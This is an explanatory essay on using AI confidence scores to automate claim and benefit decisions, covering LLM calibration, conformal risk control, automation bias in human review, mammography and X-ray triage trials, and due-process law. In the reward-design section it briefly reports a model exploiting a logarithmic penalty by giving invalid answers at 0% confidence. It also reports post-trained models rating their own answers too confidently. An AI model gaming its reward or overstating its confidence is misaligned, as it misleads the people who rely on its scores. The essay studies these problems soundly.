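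Token probabilities depend on the surrounding text, even though they look more objective. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the prompt in front of them. With a bare question, the average AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.568, barely better than chance. With the prompt that had originally produced the answers, it was 0.757. Stated confidence scored 0.702, better than token probability with the bare question but worse with the original prompt. Which measure did better clearly changed with the prompt in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A bank that rewords its prompt after testing would need to test again.

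A model can make the same mistake every time, so its repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each run of a question. On hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were difficult for it, so that error rate is a poor guide to today's systems. But a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found the same kind of overconfidence.

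Asking a second company's model helps less than one might hope, because both models may make the same mistakes. Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least for the two smaller Claude models. In Sánchez's test, models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, though how strongly depended heavily on the grading.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared all three measures on a task much like triage. Seven open models judged whether students' answers met a marking criterion, and the confident judgments could then skip human review. Stated confidence had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. Agreement needed the most computation because it took five runs, and all five gave the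 same verdict in 89.5% of cases. None of the measures ranked cases well. With a 5% limit on errors, the best run could automate only 19.5% of judgments.

A dispute desk may do better to base confidence on past human decisions than on the confidence a model states. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that classifies patients' treatment histories. The system bases its confidence on how physicians decided similar cases and how far they agreed. In simulation, this method required 28% less human review to reach a 5% error rate than using the model's stated confidence. A dispute desk could try this method with its investigators' past decisions, provided those decisions were good.

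### What post-training does to confidence

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This *post-training* often damages calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after post-training, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.066 to 0.167. Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Across the six models, post-training and the chat format together added almost 16 percentage points of calibration error.

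The same researchers found that chat models are more confident in answers presented as their own. They showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Presenting it as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A bank could copy this cheaply but would still have to check the resulting confidence percentages on its own claims.

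How a model is trained affects how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in several ways on identical data. The model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples, and 0.135 after *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise found that base models were well calibrated when researchers sampled many answers and grouped them by meaning, and that instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning broke this calibration.

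If the reward counts only correctness, a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward so that confidence counts too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Under the squared penalty, stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.60, while stating 80% gives 0.64, the highest possible. When stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so training also favors more accurate answers. With a logarithmic penalty on a toy task, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which left both its calibration error and its accuracy at zero. With the squared penalty, it reached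 34.4% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.02. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) similarly reports that, in three small language models, squared penalties gave good calibration, while rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

So language models don't have to be overconfident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that post-trained models keep an internal signal of their uncertainty that their stated confidence doesn't faithfully reflect. But a bank that buys access to a commercial model usually can't choose how the developer trained it.

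### Groups hidden in the average

Suppose the bank has fixed all this, and denials at 97% confidence really are right 97% of the time. Of 1,000 such denials, 800 concern long-standing customers, and eight of those (1%) are wrong. The other 200 concern people who opened their accounts recently, and 22 of those (11%) are wrong. The total is 30 errors, as expected at 97% confidence. But each new customer's denial has an expected cost of $220, far more than the $60 review the desk skipped.

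*Multicalibration* is a stricter standard meant to prevent this. It requires the model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap:

P(answer is right | confidence = q, person is in group G) = q, for every q and every listed G

Someone has to choose the list of groups, and the bank needs enough past claims from each group to check it. The standard does not protect a customer in a group that nobody thought to include.

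Raising the confidence threshold may not help a group that the model serves badly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases. In one dataset, on whether one sentence follows from another, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. In another, on recognising hair colour in photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell because the model was most confident where it was wrong.

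A model can be confident and wrong when it relies on a shortcut. In one dataset of chest X-rays, many of the patients with fluid around their lungs had already been treated with a chest tube. A model trained on those images can learn to detect the tube and then, with high confidence, miss the fluid in untreated patients. Similarly, a model that reviews payment disputes might learn that claims are usually false when the correct PIN was used. It would then deny, with high confidence, the claim of a customer whose PIN a thief had watched her enter. Raising the confidence threshold would prevent less certain denials of other customers' claims, but hers would still be denied.

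Jones and colleagues had more success with models trained to be about equally accurate in every group before any selection. For those models, answering fewer cases improved accuracy in each group. The training required knowing each person's group, and a bank may not have that information about its customers. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of legal triage, recommends monitoring whether deferral shifts errors from one group of applicants to another, which requires the same information.

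### New conditions and people who adapt

A model's calibration results may not hold for cases unlike those tested. When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones, Fable 5's accuracy on its most confident answers fell from 94.8% to 88.9%, while its average confidence in those answers fell by only one point.

Training a model to judge its own answers doesn't make its confidence fully reliable. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked only how consistently the model gave the same answer, which doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026)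 reports a training method that cut calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones, using a measure that combined stated confidence with agreement. After training, the model was still slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than it had been on familiar ones before training.

Fraud also makes a model's confidence harder to trust, because thieves can change their claims in response to the model. Suppose the desk automatically pays 1,000 claims a month that the model rates 95% likely to be valid, and 950 of them are. Fraudsters work out what these claims have in common and submit 500 false ones that look the same. The scores stay at 95%, but only 950 of the 1,500 claims, or 63%, are now valid. The desk loses $165,000 on the 550 invalid claims, when reviewing all 1,500 would have cost $90,000.

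Fraudsters will keep using this gap between the score and the truth until the bank closes it. When the bank retrains its model, honest customers whose claims look like the false ones also get lower scores and wait longer for their money. A test set of old claims can't measure either effect, because it contains only what people did before they learned how the desk worked.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods don't require a model's confidence percentages to be accurate. They use a sample of past cases to set a threshold with a known average error rate, whatever model produced the scores.

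Conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible answers, starts with a *held-out sample*, meaning past claims with known answers that played no part in training the model. Say there are 999 of them and the desk will accept a 5% error rate. The procedure goes like this:

1. For each held-out claim, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
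2. Put the scores in order and take the 950th lowest, which is 95% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new claim, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a claim a 97% chance of being valid, "valid" is the only answer left and the desk can act on it, but at 60% both answers remain and the claim goes to a person. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) states the threshold as a position in the ordered scores.

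At least 95% of these sets are guaranteed to contain the right answer, but the error rate among automated decisions can be higher than 5%. A set containing both answers can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on claims with a single answer, which are the ones decided automatically. If 60% of claims get a single answer and 5% of all sets are wrong, about 8% of the automated decisions are wrong.

*Conformal risk control* lets the desk choose which error to limit. Suppose the bank wants at most 0.5% of all claims to end in an automatic wrongful denial, and has a held-out sample of n = 1,999 claims. For each possible confidence threshold t, it counts W(t), the held-out claims that the model would have wrongly denied. It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

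(W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.005

Here that allows nine wrongful denials in the sample. The extra 1 counts the next claim as a mistake in advance, because its outcome is unknown. *CORA* (2026), which uses the same idea to decide which actions a phone-operating AI may take by itself, sketches the reasoning. If the next claim is no different in kind from the held-out ones, its expected loss is the average loss over the held-out claims and the next one together, and the rule keeps that average within the limit. The method is also not much stricter than necessary, since under mild conditions a bound from *ReCIRC* (2026) puts the true rate here between 0.4% and 0.5%.

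### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds if the held-out claims and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new fraud scheme breaks that condition, as does a held-out sample made up only of claims that staff found worth investigating.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over both the held-out sample and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many banks each drew their own sample, their wrongful denial rates would average at most 0.5%, but a bank with an unlucky sample could exceed that limit every day it used the resulting threshold.

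The 0.5% limit is also a share of *all* claims. If the desk automatically denies 100 of 2,000 claims, the limit allows ten of those denials, or one in ten, to be wrongful. That is more than three times the error rate at which the desk should prefer human review.

The bank might try to limit the error rate among denials instead, but the basic method can't guarantee that, because it needs a loss that never rises when the threshold does. Suppose a 95% threshold produces 100 denials with five mistakes, and a 98% threshold produces 40 denials with four mistakes. The stricter threshold makes fewer mistakes but doubles the error rate, from 5% to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the original guarantee can fail "arbitrarily badly" for losses like this, and offers guarantees for a wider range of methods. Those guarantees still limit an expected loss over cases.

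None of this limits the chance of error for the customer with the disputed $400 payment. Her claim might be one of a small set that the model nearly always gets wrong, and the bank could still easily meet its 0.5% target. The bank could truthfully tell her that its system wrongly denies at most one claim in 200, and she could still have no reason to think it had decided hers correctly.

### The price of stronger guarantees

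The bank can get a separate guarantee for each group by running the procedure on that group's claims alone, but the smaller samples allow less automation. With a 0.5% limit, a group needs at least 199 held-out claims before any threshold can qualify, and with exactly 199, a threshold qualifies only if it produces no wrongful denials in the sample. For a group with 150 claims, the formula gives 1/151, or 0.66%, even if the model made no mistakes, so the bank can't automatically deny anyone in that group. Dividing customers by age, language and type of account would soon produce many groups that small, and the guarantee within each would still be an average.

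When conditions change, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) offers a different adjustment. It drops the assumption of exchangeability and lets an operator give more weight to the past cases most relevant to the new one, such as recent ones. The guarantee loosens as the cases change, and a bank facing a new fraud scheme won't know how much they have changed. Favouring recent claims also shrinks the useful sample. In the simplest version, the desk keeps only last month's 300 claims. At the same 0.5% limit, it could then allow no wrongful denials in the sample, instead of nine, so it would have to set the threshold above the model's most confident mistake and send more claims to staff.

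## Is the human review that would be skipped any better?

Every safeguard so far hands the claim to a person when the model isn't reliable enough, which helps only if the person is more likely to get it right. The reviewers' error rates in the desk's arithmetic were invented, and they didn't account for whether the reviewer knew the model's answer. At a real desk, that answer will often be on the screen before the reviewer opens the file.

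### How the model's answer affects the reviewer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias leads people in fields such as aviation to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. A reviewer might miss a suspicious login because the model didn't flag it, or reject an honest claim because the screen reads "invalid, 0.97".

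*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 online workers caught errors in greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, but the results count only the last seven, of which four were wrong. People judged about two thirds of these seven correctly. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were on every screen. The hard mistakes in a dispute are probably more like this last kind, such as when the model has the right amount and date but is wrong about whether the customer authorised the payment.

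Half the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this as evidence that people let errors stand when correcting them takes effort. These workers did let more errors stand, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A triage desk that requires a written justification only when a reviewer overrules the model should expect reviewers to overrule it less often, whether it is right or wrong. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no real difference.

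One objection is that online workers have little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts a task that matched their own work. Of the nine, those that did the same found much less bias than the others. So experiments on the general public may exaggerate automation bias among trained investigators.

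But wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In an experiment covered by the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The very experienced ones gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the inexperienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

### When the model declines to answer

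A reviewer can't be misled by an answer that the model withholds, so deferral might solve this problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians worked through real cases of acute respiratory failure that the researchers had lightly altered. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause the condition, alone or together, so every case required three treatment decisions.

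Each clinician handled three cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the researchers had marked at least one of the AI's predictions as suspect. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other group saw a message in place of the suspect ones saying that the model was deferring to them. The results below cover only the suspect predictions, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

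| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The suspect prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and brought unneeded treatment back to normal, but it did not reduce missed treatments. The remaining gap in accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some of them took it that way anyway, or gave too much weight to the conditions the AI did mention. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed almost no increase in missed treatments, though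 the study was too small to confirm this.

This complicates Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule, which compares the model's chance of being right with the person's, because researchers usually measure the person's accuracy without a model involved. If deferral itself makes reviewers less accurate, the desk will refer too many claims. The experiment also favored the AI, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, while a real system would show reviewers some of them.

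### Hurry, and errors that rarely come up

Desks use triage because they have backlogs, so the reviewers they want to replace are often in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied how time pressure affects pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these and abandoned a right one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. They abandoned right answers at the same rate with and without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they were rushed. These are raw counts, and the balance of good and bad switches depends on how often the AI was wrong.

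Extra time may help less than expected. In Beck's experiment, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate after adjusting for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. The difficulty of checking the answer may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer might be able to agree with "invalid" in one click, but would have to get records from a merchant to check it.

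Reviewers may also miss errors because they are rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays that show disease at 1% to 20%, and suggests that radiologists who read mostly normal images may become more likely to miss the abnormal ones. This is a background remark in a review article, not an experimental result, but the desk has reason to worry about the same effect. Of 1,000 claims that the model would deny at 97% confidence, only 30 are valid. A reviewer who agrees with all 1,000 denials is right 97% of the time but catches none of the 30 wrong denials.

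A manager who ranks reviewers by accuracy could even rate a diligent reviewer below one who always clicks "agree". If the diligent reviewer wrongly overrules the model on 4% of the 970 correct denials, she makes about 39 new mistakes, more than the 30 wrongful denials she was there to find. She may still be doing good, because her mistakes are wrongful payments, which do far less harm than wrongful denials.

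### Can a human check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes and overrule it, as the policies expect. Requiring oversight therefore, he argues, leaves the danger in place while making the algorithm easier to adopt, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the human check. Without that promise of oversight, the agency might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who signed. At the health insurer Cigna, doctors allegedly supplied the human signature on denials by signing them in bulk, without opening patients' files.

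Green proposes that an agency must first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then win public approval before it starts. Green does not conclude that agencies should keep the algorithm and drop the person, which is roughly what Michigan did with its fraud system.

Defenders of human review can reply that much of the evidence comes from badly designed reviews. A desk could have its reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's, give them enough time, and let them overrule the model without asking a supervisor. It could also add *seeded test cases* to the queue, meaning old claims whose right answer it already knows. If the desk seeds 50 wrongful denials among a reviewer's cases over a few months and she catches 20, it learns that she misses more than half. In ordinary work, she would see 50 wrongful denials only after reviewing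 about 1,700 denials, and the desk would learn of the ones she missed only if somebody else found them.

These measures have limits. The pathology experts recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, and still gave up 38 correct ones. But recording those answers let the researchers count these errors, which is impossible when reviewers see the model's verdict from the start. Seeded cases work only as long as reviewers can't tell them from real ones.

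The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green asks for evidence that a particular form of oversight works, and a sensible design on paper isn't evidence. A trial that counted the cases real reviewers missed at their normal pace would satisfy both sides, and breast screening has had one.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could be used to select the scans that needed both readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

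In the AI group, the model gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, but they were told to read each scan before switching on the model's marks, which highlighted suspicious spots on the riskier scans. When two radiologists read a scan, in either group, the second could see the first one's assessment. The second reading, which the model mostly replaced, was therefore not a fully independent check.

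The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that number. The table combines this result with the earlier ones.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readings, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
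| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. More detection isn't always good, since some early growths would never have harmed the patient. But Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the low-grade growths that doctors worry about overtreating.

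The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so it passed narrowly. ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. The trial showed that dropping most second readings did no serious harm, but it didn't show a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The evidence is firmer that AI-supported screening caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%.

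The radiologists often overruled the model. They were instructed to recall any woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. In the trial's interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted the model to influence radiologists, so that they would look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The researchers saw no sign of harmful deference in the false alarms, but warned that radiologists might come to rely on the model too much over time.

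### What a dispute desk could copy

The trial is convincing partly because software randomly decided which women got the lighter check, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. A person still read every scan. The researchers could also have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, compared with the usual 5. The follow-up allowed time for missed cancers to be found, whatever the radiologist had concluded.

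A bank could randomise claims in the same way and set a stopping point, but it would struggle to copy the follow-up. A missed tumour usually grows until someone diagnoses it, while a wrongly denied customer may give up, and no registry records that she was honest. Fraudsters can also learn how to get a low score from the model and change their claims to match, which tumours can't do. The bank may keep the money when it denies a valid claim, whereas a hospital has no obvious interest in missing a cancer. And a reviewer who agrees with a wrongful denial may close the case, while a healthy woman recalled by a radiologist gets more tests.

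Even for screening, the evidence is narrow. The trial used one AI system, one make of scanner and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. It didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether some racial or ethnic groups did worse. The model both chose how many radiologists read each scan and marked suspicious spots for them, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers that a single reading would otherwise have missed, so the results may not apply to a desk that uses the score only to cut reviews and gives reviewers no help in finding errors.

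A health service could also drop the one remaining radiologist for the lowest-risk scans. In Lång and colleagues' interim figures, 30,464 women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, or one for every 5,000 or so scans. Skipping the human reading of those scans would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found. But the radiologists knew that these scores were low, so they may have missed other cancers. They also had information that the model lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled after a score of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. In a dispute, the customer's own account can matter in the same way. In a statement from *The Lancet* that ecancer republished, Jessie Gommers says that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

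### X-rays that no radiologist would read

Research on chest X-rays has addressed the question that MASAI left open. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 63,083 X-rays from five British hospital sites over a year. The trial was silent, so the model's answers didn't affect anyone's care. The model called 12,422 X-rays normal. After setting aside cases that text-reading software had mislabelled, experts found 31 clinically significant misses.

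Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. If the hospitals had let the model report normal X-rays by itself, the patients at risk would have been the 12,422 whose X-rays only the model would have read, and the miss rate among them is 0.25%, or one in 400. Even that may be too low, because the experts reviewed only cases where the model and the radiologist's report disagreed, so a problem that both missed would not count. A rival product did slightly better in a conference study covered by AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, with 15 clinically significant disagreements among 9,821 X-rays it called normal, or 0.15%.

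Whether one in 400 is acceptable depends on how many a radiologist would have missed. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) summarises a Danish study of 1,961 patients that checked an AI and the original hospital reports against the judgement of two chest radiologists. The reports had passed 158 of the 1,231 X-rays with notable findings (13%) as unremarkable. When set to catch at least 98% of notable X-rays, the AI could clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable ones, and it made fewer critical misses than the reports.

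However, when the researchers set the AI to miss as many X-rays as the reports did, its misses were more serious on average, a difference that comparing miss rates alone would not show. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thinks the AI's misses were worse because radiologists consider the patient's condition when they interpret an image and the AI doesn't.

Automation would also change the radiologists' work. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that British rules currently prohibit fully automatic reports because a human must sign each one. If the rules changed, they expect radiologists would read a larger share of difficult X-rays, which could tire them and cause more errors. Radiologists who rarely saw a normal X-ray might also become less sure of what one looks like. Similarly, if a dispute desk automates its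 easy claims, its reviewers' old error rates may no longer apply.

### The comparison a desk needs

Before it skips a review, the desk needs error rates on the same kind of claim for the model alone, a person alone, and a person working with the model under ordinary conditions. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical claims that the model would deny at 97% confidence, 30 of which are valid. It includes two versions of a person working with the model, to show how much the design of the review can matter. The error counts are invented, and the costs are the desk's usual $2,000 for a wrongful denial, $300 for a wrongful payment and $40 of staff time for each review.

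| Who decides | Wrongful denials | Wrongful payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 30 | 0 | $60,000 |
| A person who never sees the model's answer | 7 | 20 | $60,000 |
| A person who sees the model's answer first | 18 | 5 | $77,500 |
| A person who answers first, then sees the model's answer | 4 | 10 | $51,000 |

A bank that compared only the top two rows would conclude that review spares 23 honest customers without changing the total cost. But if its reviewers actually work as in the third row, it is paying $40,000 for a check that leaves most wrongful denials uncorrected. Dropping the review would save money, but hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has given her own would save more and protect more customers. Where the law requires an investigation, the bank may not be able to drop the review.

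To find out which row it is in, the desk can randomly assign claims to each arrangement and have senior investigators rework a sample from scratch without knowing which arrangement produced each decision. The reviewers should keep their normal pace and caseload during the test, because the desk needs to know how well they review in practice, which a test with an hour per claim wouldn't show.

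## What does due process require before someone loses a benefit?

A bank can run a trial comparing reviewers with a model to find which arrangement makes the least costly mistakes. A government agency that ran the same trial would also have to meet a constitutional requirement. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government, and the Fourteenth forbids the states, to take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Between 1970 and 1983, the Supreme Court worked out much of what that means for people on benefits. The justices were already arguing about error rates, the cost of hearings and which questions need a person.

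### Who owes due process, and for what

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Powell described procedural due process as a constraint on "governmental decisions". It therefore applies to a private firm, such as the bank with the dispute desk, only when the firm acts for the government.

Due process can also apply when a private party uses the government's legal powers against someone. Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, describes the case of Cynthia McCahey, who found in 1983 that her bank account had been frozen under New York's debt collection procedures. The account held only welfare payments, which state law protected from debt collectors. A federal appeals court reviewed the procedures under the Constitution and upheld them. If her bank had frozen the account under its own fraud policy, she would ordinarily have had no constitutional claim. It is less clear whether due process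 applies to a bank that distributes benefits for a state.

Benefits count as property if a law entitles the people who qualify to receive them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a Supreme Court case about welfare payments in New York City, Justice Brennan's majority opinion compared these payments with pensions, professional licences and farm subsidies. Justice Black replied in dissent that it "strains credulity" to call a payment someone's property while the government denies that they qualify for it. In 1976 the government accepted that disability benefits were property too.

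For due process to apply, the decision must also single someone out. In *Mailing It In*, a law student's article on benefit notices, Lukoff (2025) points out that the government can change a policy for everyone without notifying each person.

### Three officials and no hearing

When the New York recipients sued, the city could stop their payments without notice. It then adopted a procedure that looks fairly careful. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and persuade a supervisor. The supervisor sent a letter with reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. The recipient could still get a full hearing afterwards, and those who won received back pay, but officials conceded that they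 missed the deadlines for these hearings.

In New York, as many as three officials might consider a case before the money stopped. The Supreme Court still held the procedure unconstitutional, because recipients couldn't appear before the official who made the final decision, give evidence orally or question the witnesses against them. An agency that plans to defend its automated triage by pointing to a human reviewer should worry that this may not be enough if recipients can't talk to the person who decides.

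The Court required a hearing before termination, with advance notice of the reasons. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give a short explanation of the decision based on the evidence. The hearing could be informal, and recipients could bring a lawyer, but the city didn't have to provide one.

Brennan's main reason was that a recipient whose payments stop by mistake may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". He also thought written statements were a poor substitute for speech, because many recipients couldn't write effectively and couldn't use a letter to answer concerns the official raised later. He considered written statements least adequate when the case depended on whether someone was telling the truth. The Court weighed the recipients' interest against the cost of hearings and of payments to ineligible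 people in the meantime, most of which the city would never recover, and found the recipients' interest clearly greater.

Black complained that the government would now have to keep paying people who its officials were already "persuaded" had no right to the money. His complaint describes the rule accurately. Officials had to provide a hearing even when they were certain about a recipient, and it is hard to see why a model's 99% confidence would remove that requirement.

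### The three factors in Mathews

Six years later the Court ruled the other way on a similar claim about disability benefits. Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he told the state agency in a questionnaire that he was no better. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided his disability was over. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency confirmed its decision and his payments ended. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before his payments ended.

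He lost by six votes to two. Powell wrote that the process due generally depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of wrongly taking it under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra or different safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would require

On the first, Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, so a person who loses them may have savings, family income or other public aid. He admitted that the hardship could still be serious, because the wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year. On the second, most cases depended on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve, and the recipient's representative could see the whole file before benefits stopped. On the third, hearings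 would cost money, and so would benefits paid to ineligible people while they waited. Powell added that the cost might "come out of the pockets of the deserving", since a benefit programme has limited funds.

Brennan, who dissented with Justice Marshall, called the claim of limited hardship speculative. While the case went on, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The majority's test did not directly account for these losses because it was based on how much a typical disability recipient would suffer.

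### The factors as an inequality

Mathews contains no formula, but the factors are easy to write as one. Let e₀ be the share of terminations that are wrong under the existing procedure, and e₁ the share that would be wrong with an extra safeguard. Let L be the loss to a person whose benefits end wrongly, and B the government's added cost per case. The government must provide the safeguard if:

(e₀ − e₁) × L > B

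Like the inequality above, the dispute desk's rule for denials compares the harm that an extra step prevents, on the left side, with the cost of that step, on the right. At the desk's usual costs, a review is worthwhile if $2,000 × p − $20 > $40, where p is the probability that the claim is valid and $20 is the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.

The desk works out p for each claim, while the Court sets the procedure for a whole category of decisions. Under Mathews, disability recipients get the same process whether their cases are hopeless or excellent. An agency that gave hearings only to people whom a model rated as likely to win would be treating people in the same category differently, which Powell did not endorse in his opinion.

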